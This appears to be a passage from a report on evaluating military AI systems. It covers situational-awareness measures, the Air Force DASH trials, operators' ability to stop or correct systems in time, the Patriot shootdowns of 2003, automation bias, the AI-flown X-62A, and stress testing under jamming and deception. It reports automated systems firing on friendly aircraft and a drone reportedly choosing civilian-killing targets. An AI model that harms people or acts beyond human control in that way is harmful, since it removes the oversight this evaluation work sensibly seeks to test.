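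*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) gives an example of a freeze, from an experiment in which participants worked with a robot through either an augmented-reality headset or a mobile device. At three points, the researchers whited out the headset's display, told the participant to stand still and paused the robot. They then asked three questions about the robot and three about the surroundings, where distractions included a remote-controlled car. Pausing the robot kept the correct answers from changing while the participant was giving them.

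Scoring can be simple. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), researchers asked one question at each level about each ground robot, five times per trial. Each correct answer earned one point, for a maximum of 30. They reported improvement as a percentage of the first score, which can mislead a buyer because the same gain looks larger when the first score is low. Going from 5 points to 10 is a 100% improvement, while going from 20 to 25 is only 25%, although both are gains of five points.

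SAGAT can detect differences that matter to a buyer. Green and colleagues cite an early study in which Endsley used it to compare old and new aircraft electronics and found that upgrades to the targeting system helped operators find enemy aircraft. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews covering more than 477 studies, identified 38 ways of measuring awareness. Most had little evidence of validity. SAGAT had the most evidence, although there were concerns about how practical it is to use.

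The main scientific objection is that the freeze changes the awareness it is meant to measure. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who study how people work with automation, argued in 1995 that stopping a simulation to question a pilot is likely to disturb the pilot's awareness, according to the methods page *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*. Endsley maintains that the method isn't intrusive. Testers can check whether freezes affect crews' performance on their own system by comparing exercises with and without them, but this won't show whether crews memorise more than usual because they expect questions.

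Freezing is also hard outside a simulator. Testers can't pause a live aircraft in flight, and halting a battalion in the field takes long enough for people to talk to one another. Salmon's *Situation awareness measurement*, an older review of methods for military command systems, concluded that nobody had yet produced a valid and reliable technique for that setting. This is compatible with the later review's finding that SAGAT was the best-supported method overall, because the best-supported method may still be unproven in a busy headquarters.

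### Questions during the task, self-ratings and results

Real-time probes avoid the freeze because a tester asks questions over the radio or on a screen while the operator keeps working. In the best-known version, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the displays stay visible and the tester times the answer. An operator who knows that the bridge-layers are on the north road, or where to look for them, will answer quickly.

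The methods page *situation awareness* describes real-time probes as less intrusive than freezes but less thorough, because testers can ask fewer questions. The probes suit live exercises better, but they add to the operator's work, and a question about the north road may draw attention to vehicles the operator had missed. SPAM and SAGAT also measure somewhat different things. An operator who can find a fact on the screen but can't recall it may score well on SPAM and badly on SAGAT.

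Self-ratings are much cheaper. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators give ten ratings after a mission. Three concern the demands on their attention (*D*), four the attention they had available (*S*) and three their understanding of the situation (*U*). *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) gives the formula:

SART score = *U* − (*D* − *S*)

An operator who reports 12 for understanding, 8 for demand and 20 for available attention scores 24. Another who reports 18, 18 and 20 understands the situation much better by their own account but scores only 20, because demand is subtracted from the score. A display that leaves out half the enemy could therefore raise the score by making the mission seem less demanding.

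People also don't know what they have failed to notice, and a crew that has just won a simulated battle may remember having understood it well. Green and colleagues report that SART predicted mission performance only weakly across several studies. Self-ratings are still useful alongside probes, because comparing the two can reveal overconfidence that neither would show alone, as when a crew rates its understanding highly but answers half the questions wrong.

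Expert observers can rate a crew during the mission, which removes the reliance on memory. But they see only behaviour, so they can't tell whether a soldier staring silently at the screen is concentrating or confused.

The last option is to infer awareness from results. If the crew destroyed the bridge-layers in time, it presumably understood what was happening. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a statistical synthesis of 87 studies, found a moderate association between awareness and task performance. This is a reason to measure awareness, but the association is too weak for performance to serve as the measure. A crew can succeed by luck or by doing what the software recommends. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators of several drones found 20% more targets when a program advised them what to do next, but this doesn't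 establish that they understood the situation better.

Green and colleagues recommend choosing a measure based on the system's purpose. If a system might affect awareness but isn't meant to improve it, a well-tested self-rating may be enough. If it is meant to improve awareness, as most command and surveillance systems are, the requirement should specify which level of awareness will improve and how. Testers should then use objective measures to compare operators on the new system with operators on the old one. A claim of better awareness would need probe scores from such a comparison to withstand hostile scrutiny.

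### An invented example of a better display and worse understanding

Suppose an army tests an AI display against the digital map that its headquarters already use. Twelve operators each take part in two exercises, one with each display, and half of them start with the AI display so that practice doesn't favour either. The enemy has 40 vehicles. Testers freeze each exercise four times and ask two questions at each of the three levels, which gives 96 answers per level for each display. All the numbers are invented.

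| | Old map | AI display |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy vehicles shown, out of 40 | 22 | 36 |
| Right answers on perception, out of 96 | 67 | 60 |
| Right answers on comprehension, out of 96 | 62 | 46 |
| Right answers on projection, out of 96 | 53 | 36 |

The AI display shows 90% of the enemy's vehicles, compared with 55% on the old map, but the operators' overall score falls from 63% to 49%. Operators plotted each report on the old map by hand and had to think about where it belonged. The AI display adds the symbols automatically, and there are more of them to remember.

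The small fall in perception might be harmless, because operators don't have to memorise positions they can read off a screen. Testers could repeat the perception questions with the display visible to see whether the scores recover. The falls in comprehension and projection are more worrying, because the display shows 36 symbols but not that two of the units they represent are about to bridge the river.

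The display may still be worth buying, because seeing 14 more vehicles may help commanders make better decisions. The testers should measure whether it does. But the supplier could no longer claim that the display improves situational awareness. It might have to redesign the display, for example by marking the few vehicles whose movements threaten the unit's plan, and repeat the test.

Green and colleagues describe an experiment by Endsley in which operators had poorer comprehension of the situation with full automation than with partial automation or none.

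### People against AI in the DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared people and AI on tactical tasks in a series of simulations called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The Air Force ran three of them in 2025. The participants are mainly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre, and software developers, who build tools for them in about two weeks.

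DASH 2, in July 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon for each target. The official account is Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Six companies and an Air Force team watched crews work without AI, then built and revised their tools. The final runs compared crews alone with crews using the tools, measuring speed, number of options and quality. The software generated 30 times as many options as the human-only teams, with about the same accuracy.

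The reported gain in speed depends on how it is calculated. Col. John Ohlund, who directed the project, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude said people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that this was 400 times as many plans per minute. On the same figures, the AI finished its set 120 times faster. None of these ratios clearly measures the time until somebody has checked a plan and can act on it, which is what a commander needs to know.

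Checking the AI's plans may take a while. The general said that some were not completely viable and that the errors were subtle, such as not choosing the right sensor for the weather. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Even if 90% of those were valid, about 30 per problem would be faulty. The software ranked its suggestions, so crews would probably look only at the top few, and a buyer should ask for the error rate among those.

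In September 2025, DASH 3 moved on to full courses of action for problems such as planning a long-range strike or relocating aircraft from a damaged base, with operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The best AI tool reached 97%, and the AI tools worked up to 90% faster.

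The comparison has several weaknesses that make AI's win less decisive than it looks. It sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Some of that tool's lead may be luck, which testers could check by giving it new problems. Ohlund himself listed other reservations in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One operator was a junior airman with no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. The company with the best tool had reformatted all the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

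Another limitation is that the simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. The 97% may therefore provide little evidence about the kind of mistake the general described after DASH 2.

The 48% and 97% figures also don't cover the arrangement the Air Force says it wants, in which people use AI and make the final decision. One participant described some of the AI's outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. To find out whether these teams do better than people or AI alone, testers would have to give all three the same problems and score the plans without knowing who made them.

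The published accounts also give no scores for situational awareness. DefenseScoop wrote that the DASH 2 tools gave operators a more complete picture of the battlespace, and several battle managers said the exercise had made them think of ships or satellites they would normally have overlooked. Researchers from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance, workload and teamwork, but Henley reports no probe results.

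The later experiments leave the same gap. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three AI tools, one to identify objects, one to match weapons to them and one to draw up plans. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, a captain said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time it had previously needed for one, but the analysis was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that, after the latest DASH, the scientist leading the research said a well-designed human-machine team could free up an operator's cognitive resources. Freeze probes could test whether operators use that spare attention to understand the battle. They would be fairly easy to add, since DASH takes place in simulation and the practice runs in DASH 2 lasted only 45 minutes.

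### Knowledge spread across a staff

Some researchers think that testing individuals measures the wrong thing. Pfaff, of the US Army War College, argues that thinking in a combat unit is shared among people, tools and their surroundings. In the company by the river, the drone operator may recognise the bridge-layers, a second soldier may know where the missile team is, and the screen may show all the distances. Nobody could answer every test question, yet the company might respond well. Blanking the screen makes the test even less representative, because it removes part of what the company thinks with.

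Pfaff would assess whether the whole system of people and machines fits its environment. Commanders would judge repeatedly during operations whether it presents relevant information clearly, produces plausible explanations and adapts when events prove it wrong. That may be a sensible way to run a headquarters, but it doesn't give a buyer an error rate or a score for comparing two products.

Defenders of probes reply that testers can adapt them to teams. In a 2021 review of studies that used SAGAT and SPAM with individuals and teams, Endsley argued for using SAGAT in team settings, according to UC San Diego's *Situational Awareness*. She invented SAGAT, so independent support would carry more weight. The practical case is still fairly strong, because testers can ask each person only about what their job requires, so the drone operator loses no points for not knowing where the missile team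 is. Testers can also put a few common questions to everyone who needs the same fact.

Even a full set of individual scores can't show whether information moves between people in time. Testers can measure this by giving one member of the staff a new fact, such as the bridge-layers' change of route, and timing how long the commander takes to learn it. They should also check whether the commander receives it accurately.

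## Whether people can direct, correct and stop the system

An operator can understand a situation and still be unable to change it. Suppose a soldier sees that the software has labelled a bus as a missile launcher, and a drone is already diving on the bus. To stop the strike, the soldier needs a working control, a link to the drone and enough time. Manageability is the degree to which people can direct, correct, stop and recover a system in the time available. The definition includes a time limit because people can eventually switch off almost any system.

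### Manageability and related terms

Governments use several similar phrases, most of them harder to test. "Governable" is one of five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Under this principle, systems should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people should be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The Pentagon requires operational testers to evaluate AI against these principles. Its manual also covers how often a system performs unintended tasks and how quickly it responds to users. But a system with an off switch might pass as governable even if nobody could reach the switch in time.

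Under Directive 3000.09, the people who command and operate a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. This concerns the decision to use force more than control of the machine afterwards. A commander who studies a target carefully and launches a missile at it has exercised judgment, even if nobody can recall the missile. The directive's phrase has no agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and US diplomats explained in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. The 2012 version did not contain the phrase "human in the loop", according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, although many people believe the directive requires one, meaning a person who must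 approve each attack. That version required a demanding review of autonomous weapons by senior officials, with some exemptions, but did not ban them.

The Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 version, is due for an update. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to be public, so buyers still have to work from the 2023 text.

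The memorandum also defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This is close to manageability but has no time limit. It defines "steerability" as shaping a system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives, which is mostly a job for developers before a battle.

In United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, campaigners and many governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". It generally means that people should understand a weapon well enough, and have enough say over each attack, to be responsible for the result, but it has no settled definition. The talks have moved away from strict requirements. In September 2026 the United States and Russia got a rule removed from the draft that a person must verify any target selected by AI, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules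 for combat AI* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. The draft also no longer requires weapons to operate "predictably" and "reliably".

American doctrine may be heading the same way. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an unpublished revision from April 2026 that envisages AI systems initiating actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If AI systems do start to act first, people's ability to interrupt them will be the main safeguard, and buyers will need to know how well it works.

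### Five abilities to test

Testers can assess manageability by dividing it into five abilities. Users should be able to predict what the system will do, notice when it is going wrong, redirect it, stop it and recover it.

To test whether operators can predict the system's behaviour, evaluators describe a situation, ask what the system will do, and then run the system in that situation. For example, they might ask whether a drone will keep following a lorry that drives behind a school. The questions should include cases near the edge of the operating envelope, because an operator can predict what the system does in ordinary cases without knowing its limits.

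To test whether a crew notices faults, testers plant some without warning, such as a false label, a frozen video feed or a position that slowly drifts. They record how many faults the crew finds and how long it takes. They must also count how often the crew interrupts a system that is working properly, because a crew could catch every fault by stopping every attack. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists "failure path testing" among its methods, but states that the department's measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature.

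Redirection means changing the task partway through. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive leaves it unclear whether the swarm may now hunt them one by one under the original approval. Testers can stage this scenario once the buyer has decided whether the drones should attack, ask for approval again or return. They can then send a new order and measure how long each drone takes to follow it.

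Testers should give the stop command at several points in an attack, including very late, and record everything the system does afterwards. Recovery means returning the system to a known, working state. If the recognition software withdraws a false label but the planning software keeps the target on its list, the crew has not corrected the mistake. Once the system is delivered, recovery also depends on somebody watching for faults. GAO questioned officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in service, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of those projects were at an early stage.

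Test results apply only to the mode that the testers used. The Altius, a drone made by the US arms company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company has said that an operator makes the final decision to attack. If the armed forces could later remove that step by changing a setting, they would need to test the drone separately without it.

### An intervention-time budget

In a hypothetical case, a drone selects the wrong vehicle, and the attack becomes irreversible 12 seconds later. The crew can prevent it only if all the steps between the mistake and the correction take less than 12 seconds in total.

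| Step | Seconds | What testers time |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 2 | From the planted fault until a warning appears |
| Understanding | 4 | From the warning until the operator identifies the fault |
| Decision | 3 | From then until the operator presses "abort" |
| Link | 1 | From the button until the command reaches the drone |
| System response | 1 | From the command's arrival until the drone breaks off |
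| Total | 11 | |

margin = 12 − (2 + 4 + 3 + 1 + 1) = 1 second

If jamming adds 3 seconds of delay to the link, the total time rises to 14 seconds and the command takes effect 2 seconds too late, even though the operator reacts just as quickly.

Testers can measure the alarm, the link and the system's response from synchronised logs, and repeat the measurements thousands of times without a crew. To measure how long understanding and decision take, they need ordinary operators with their usual workload. Asking an operator to name the fault aloud may slow the response, so in some runs testers should time these two steps together. They should also check the 12 seconds by using a simulator or an unarmed drone and sending the abort command later and later until it fails.

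An average of 11 seconds can be dangerous even without jamming. If total intervention times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, about a quarter of interventions will take longer than 12 seconds without jamming, and about nine in ten will with it. The buyer therefore needs to know what share of interventions succeed in time and how long the slowest ones take.

One operator may also supervise several drones. If two raise an alarm at once, the second has to wait 7 seconds while the operator understands the first and decides what to do. Correcting the second drone then takes 18 seconds, so the attack goes ahead.

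The alarm is the least dependable item in the time budget because it works only if the system detects its own mistake. If the software assigns high confidence to a false label, it raises no alarm, and the operator has to spot the error unaided. That may take far longer than 2 seconds or never happen.

ARI, a US advocacy group on AI policy, wants Congress to require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for urgent defence. In this example, the operator needs 7 seconds just to understand and decide. A legal minimum could stop designs that allow the least time, but tasks differ in how much time they need, so a supplier could comply and still leave the operator too little.

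Changing the default, meaning what a drone does when the operator hasn't replied, may help more than speeding up the operator. A drone that needs approval to attack loses the shot if the reply is late, whereas one that attacks unless somebody objects may kill the people on a bus before the objection arrives. A buyer should ask which default applies in each mode, and whether it changes when the link fails.

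### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Its software classifies each object on the radar, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The system can fire by itself in automatic mode, but an operator must authorise the shot in semi-automatic mode. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The software followed written rules rather than using machine learning, which made its errors easier to trace.

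The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry, whose report the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that Patriot had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery queried the aircraft's identification transponder and got no reply. The Patriot crew believed a missile was heading towards them and fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

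The board found several causes. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning in the cockpit, and the battery lacked the codes for a second identification mode. The Patriot crew was fully trained, but the training focused on recognising generic threats and gave little practice at spotting false alarms.

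The battery was also working alone. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had to reach its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous operation", meaning that the unit was isolated, not that the machine fired by itself. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

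The crew had about a minute to decide, five times as long as in the invented time budget, which was enough time to intervene. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and Patriot would probably have reclassified it. But they had no good reason to wait, because no alarm indicated that the classification was doubtful and they had learned in training that waiting could be fatal.

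On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's investigation found that the missile crews had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, gives a fuller account in *Army of None* (2018), based partly on an interview with John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot. After the loss of the Tornado, units kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. When a false ballistic-missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready. On this account, the precaution failed because the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready, without a separate order to shoot.

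In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, probably successfully each time. The board blamed the shootdowns on poor identification of friendly aircraft, weak links between air-defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating in which crews learned to trust the software. That way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were only nine missiles and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

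The base-rate problem applies here too. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500, so a pre-war trial with a few hundred ordinary flights would probably have missed the danger. Testers could have found the contributing factors by testing for them deliberately. They could have flown friendly jets towards a battery on steep approaches with their transponders off, and counted how often Patriot classified them as missiles. They could also have cut the battery's links, planted false missile tracks to see whether crews questioned them, and moved launchers from standby to ready in every mode to see what happened.

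The Defense Science Board noted that identification had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Better tests would therefore have helped only if someone had acted on the results.

### Automation bias in civilians and trained crews

The Patriot crews seem to have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, but two accidents cannot establish how common it is. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied it in an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States.

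Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or an adversary. After some practice, they gave a first answer, and many then received a recommendation and a chance to change their answer. The researchers varied whether the recommendation came from a human analyst or AI, and how thoroughly they said the adviser had been tested. A participant who abandoned a correct answer to follow wrong advice showed over-reliance. One who rejected correct advice from AI might have shown the opposite, algorithm aversion.

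People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias was highest among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew the most. How often participants switched their answers also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence and how the adviser was described.

The result suggests that a short introductory course might increase soldiers' over-reliance by giving them confidence without much understanding, although the experiment didn't test a course. It compared people who already differed in their knowledge and may have differed in other ways too. The participants were also members of the public who were not under attack and faced no consequences for a mistake.

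Research gives little reason to expect that training makes people immune to automation bias. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed earlier studies, many of them from aviation. They found automation bias in both novices and experts, and concluded that training or instructions could not prevent it and that working in a team did not remove it. There is little newer evidence from soldiers. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* reports that Pentagon investigators have cited excessive reliance on Maven, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery, in connection with the US air war on Iran. If accurate, this suggests that trained staff over-rely on AI in real operations, but it doesn't show how often this happens, or whether they would have caught the errors without the software.

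A buyer can measure the effect on its own crews. Suppose crews working without the software misidentify 10 of 100 vehicles. Similar crews then see the same 100 vehicles, all wrongly labeled and mixed in with many correctly labeled vehicles. If they misidentify 40 of the 100, the wrong labels raised the error rate by 30 percentage points. The planted errors should be about as rare as the software's real ones, because a crew that sees one every few minutes will become suspicious. Keeping them rare makes the trial long and expensive, but a short trial would probably make the crews look more vigilant than they are.

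### The AI-flown X-62A

Some systems act too fast for even an alert crew to correct them. The best-known attempt to test AI under those conditions uses the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School operates at Edwards Air Force Base in California. AI first flew the aircraft in December 2022, in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In September 2023 it flew practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16.

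The X-62A tests had several safeguards. Developers tested the software in simulation before each flight, and safety pilots on board could switch the AI off and take over. The aircraft also had automatic limits. If the AI exceeded them, the computers would disengage it and return control to the pilot. This is a form of what the Department of Defense calls runtime assurance, in which a simpler and better-understood monitor checks a complex program and can override it. The dogfights used no live weapons and began with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to head-on attacks.

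DARPA reported that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they could have covered the gap in just over a second, too little time for a pilot to see a mistake and react. Safety at that range depended on the automatic limits and the rules the AI had learned to follow, while the pilot was a safeguard against slower failures.

According to DARPA, the safety pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the AI could fly close to another aircraft without obvious danger, but weak evidence that a pilot could notice a fault and take over in time, because no emergency required it. The pilots were also highly trained, had only one aircraft to watch, could feel it move and needed no radio link to reach the controls. An operator on the ground who supervises several drones through jamming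 has none of these advantages.

Developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. That is fast for experimental aviation, but it means the flights tested a series of versions rather than one finished product. The AI learned partly through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The Pentagon's manual for operational testers doesn't yet cover that method, so a fighter based on this research would reach operational testing without an agreed procedure.

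### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Commanders can reasonably object to judging a system by how reliably it stops. A Patriot battery that shuts down during a missile attack leaves people undefended. A driverless lorry that halts when its software is unsure may block a convoy under fire. If a drone stops whenever it loses its link, the enemy can stop it with a jammer. ARI, which favours tighter limits, accepts that lost communications are the strongest operational case for autonomy, but adds that mistakes are also most dangerous then, because nobody can intervene.

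The answer is to give the system several fallback modes between normal operation and shutdown:

| Fallback | Possible use | What a test should try to provoke |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before firing | A doubtful classification | Missiles getting through while the crew decides |
| Track but do not fire | A friendly aircraft nearby | A late return to normal defence |
| Continue moving without attacking | A lost link | Entry into an area that the crew has since closed |
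| Go to a safe place | Damage or lost navigation | An enemy waiting there, or civilians |
| Shut down | Uncontrolled behaviour | Collision, capture or a blocked road |

Under Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon that loses communications may attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. This rule does not cover weapons designed to choose their own targets. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) describes a Russian drone that reportedly did so in July 2026. Operators directed it towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, where its software apparently chose the propane tanks, and three civilians died.

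Testers have to try each fallback mode under the conditions that would trigger it. They should measure how long the system takes to enter the mode, whether the crew knows which mode it is in, and whether the crew can get it out again. They should also test the changes between modes, since the F/A-18 was apparently lost during one. Five modes allow 20 such changes, and every extra mode adds more. A designer who adds a fallback for every danger may therefore produce a system that crews can't follow and testers can't finish testing. A few modes that the crew has practised are probably safer.

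The right fallback, like the right alarm threshold, depends on the mission. Holding fire for 10 seconds may be sensible when many friendly aircraft are in the area but disastrous when ballistic missiles are arriving. A trial should therefore count the real threats that each fallback lets through as well as the wrong attacks it prevents.

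## Extreme conditions and how to reproduce them in a test

A drone's fallback mode may work in calm conditions but fail when the drone is overheating and its operator has been awake for 30 hours. Before anyone can test for this, the buyer and supplier have to agree on the system's operating envelope, the range of conditions it should withstand.

For a reconnaissance drone with target-recognition software, the envelope might include air temperatures from −20 to 45°C, winds of up to 40 km/h, a video link that loses up to 10% of its data, and operators who have been on duty for up to 12 hours. It should also set a required level of performance, such as 90% recall. Otherwise a supplier could claim success for a drone that still flies at 45°C but misses half the targets. The temperature limit also needs precise wording, because a computer in a dark case in direct sun gets much hotter than the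 air around it. A trial in a shaded hangar and one on a desert ridge may both take place "at 45°C" and give different results.

Testers should run the system well inside its operating envelope, near the limits and somewhat beyond them. Nobody expects the system to work beyond those limits, but the buyer needs to know whether it warns the crew or keeps labelling vehicles with high confidence.

In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) argues that US forces should presume poor or absent connectivity in most future operations. If that is right, jamming and lost links belong within the system's operating envelope, though some suppliers may want to treat them as exceptional. Daniels also wants testers to expose the AI to distribution shift by using battlefield conditions absent from its training.

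### Five kinds of stress

Physical stress includes heat, cold, dust, smoke, rain and vibration. Many processors slow down to avoid damage when they overheat. If heat slows a recognition model from 30 pictures a second to 10, a lorry travelling at 60 km/h moves 1.7 metres between pictures instead of 0.6, and the software may lose track of it. Users have to cope with sweat, gloves and heavy loads. An early version of one Army tablet program made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

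Testers can study the effect of heat in a climatic chamber by feeding the same recorded video to the computer at 20°C and at 50°C. The input is identical, so a consistent difference in the output must come from the heat. They should log the processor's temperature, speed and errors. A chamber can't show what happens when a tired soldier has carried the equipment up a hill, so testers also need a field trial.

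Electromagnetic stress comes mainly from jammers, which transmit noise on the frequencies a radio uses. A jammer can cut off a drone's video, its control link or its satellite navigation. When the video link is jammed, software on the ground gets broken pictures and the operator may be steering by a frozen one, although software on board still gets clean pictures from the drone's camera.

In open air, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the antennas are similar, the strength of the jamming at the drone, relative to the operator's signal, is:

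jamming / signal = (*P*ⱼ / *P*ₛ) × (*d*ₛ / *d*ⱼ)²

Here *P*ⱼ and *P*ₛ are the power of the jammer and of the operator's transmitter, and *d*ⱼ and *d*ₛ are their distances from the drone. Suppose both have the same power. If the drone is 4 km from its operator and 1 km from the jammer, the jamming is 16 times as strong as the signal. If the operator is also 1 km away, the two are equal. Short-range test flights can therefore make a drone look much more resistant to jamming than it would be at full range, so testers should report the distances as well as the jammer's power. Outdoor jamming can disrupt aircraft and telephones, so testers usually need permission for it, but they can do much of the testing in a shielded chamber instead.

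Networks can degrade without jamming, for example when a ridge blocks a radio or too many users overload a link. The military abbreviation for poor network conditions is DDIL (denied, degraded, intermittent and limited). Under these conditions, software that combines reports from many units will work from old or incomplete data, and an operator who sees an empty patch of map may not know whether the area has no enemy or no working sensor. If each relay in a chain delivers 95% of messages and nobody resends the rest, a message that needs five relays has a 77% chance of arriving.

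To impose this stress, testers can put a device between two computers that delays or discards a chosen share of the data. They then measure how many messages arrive, how late they are, and how long the map takes to become correct once the link returns. Operational testers already have some of the equipment for this. DOT&E's *Test Instrumentation Examples 3.0* describes instruments that monitored digital message traffic and supplied completion rates. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army 4th Infantry Division tests next-generation command systems* quotes a soldier from an earlier Army trial, who said that data feeds returned "seamlessly" after simulated jamming ended. Testers could use a log to measure how many seconds that took and identify which messages never arrived.

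Deception includes decoys, camouflage, false radio messages and fake navigation signals. Unlike bad weather, an enemy looks for whatever works and repeats it. Suppose the software finds 19 of 20 real launchers. The enemy then adds 40 decoys, and the software mistakes half of them for launchers. It now raises 39 alarms, 20 of them for decoys. Its recall hasn't changed, but crews who trust the alarms will waste about half their munitions.

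A separate team should design the deceptions and be free to change them as it learns. DOT&E already discussed an "aggressive, adaptive threat" in its 2015 account of Army network tests, *Network Integration Evaluation (NIE)*. The testers should count how many decoys the software and the crew each accept, and record what the deception cost, because a system fooled by a painted sheet is more worrying than one fooled by an expensive replica.

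Fatigue, fear and overload change what people type into the model and how carefully they check its output. Testers can add drones or messages to raise the workload, run exercises through the night to tire the crew, and count how many planted faults the crew catches. A simple reaction test helps to separate the effects of tiredness from those of a badly designed display. The soldier presses a button whenever a light appears, and the tester counts the responses that take longer than half a second. If these slow responses increase along with the missed faults, fatigue is a likely cause.

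### Project Convergence Capstone 6

The US Army combined many of these stresses in Project Convergence Capstone 6 at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert. It ran from 20 to 29 July 2026 (U.S. Army, *Army announces Project Convergence-Capstone 6*, 2026). More than 8,500 soldiers came from the 4th Infantry Division alone (DefenseScoop, *More reach, more to carry, more to learn*). With allied troops and other personnel, the total exceeded 9,700 (Borgeson, *Project Convergence-Capstone 6*, 2026).

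The main subject was Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a set of radios, computers and software that is replacing the Army's separate command systems. It puts more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors into one interface, built around software from Anduril. The U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* reports that vehicles serving as "hubs" carry their own computers so that nearby units can keep using applications when the wider network fails. Soldiers also tried drones and other equipment, for a total of more than 90 technologies.

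Their opponent was the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, the resident unit that plays the enemy at Fort Irwin. Both sides fired blanks. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) explains that a team of over 100 simulation specialists added forces the Army could not bring to the desert, including neighbouring divisions. The simulated units sent messages across the real network, and the team could increase the traffic as needed. A separate group of more than 100 assessors recorded the results on the ground.

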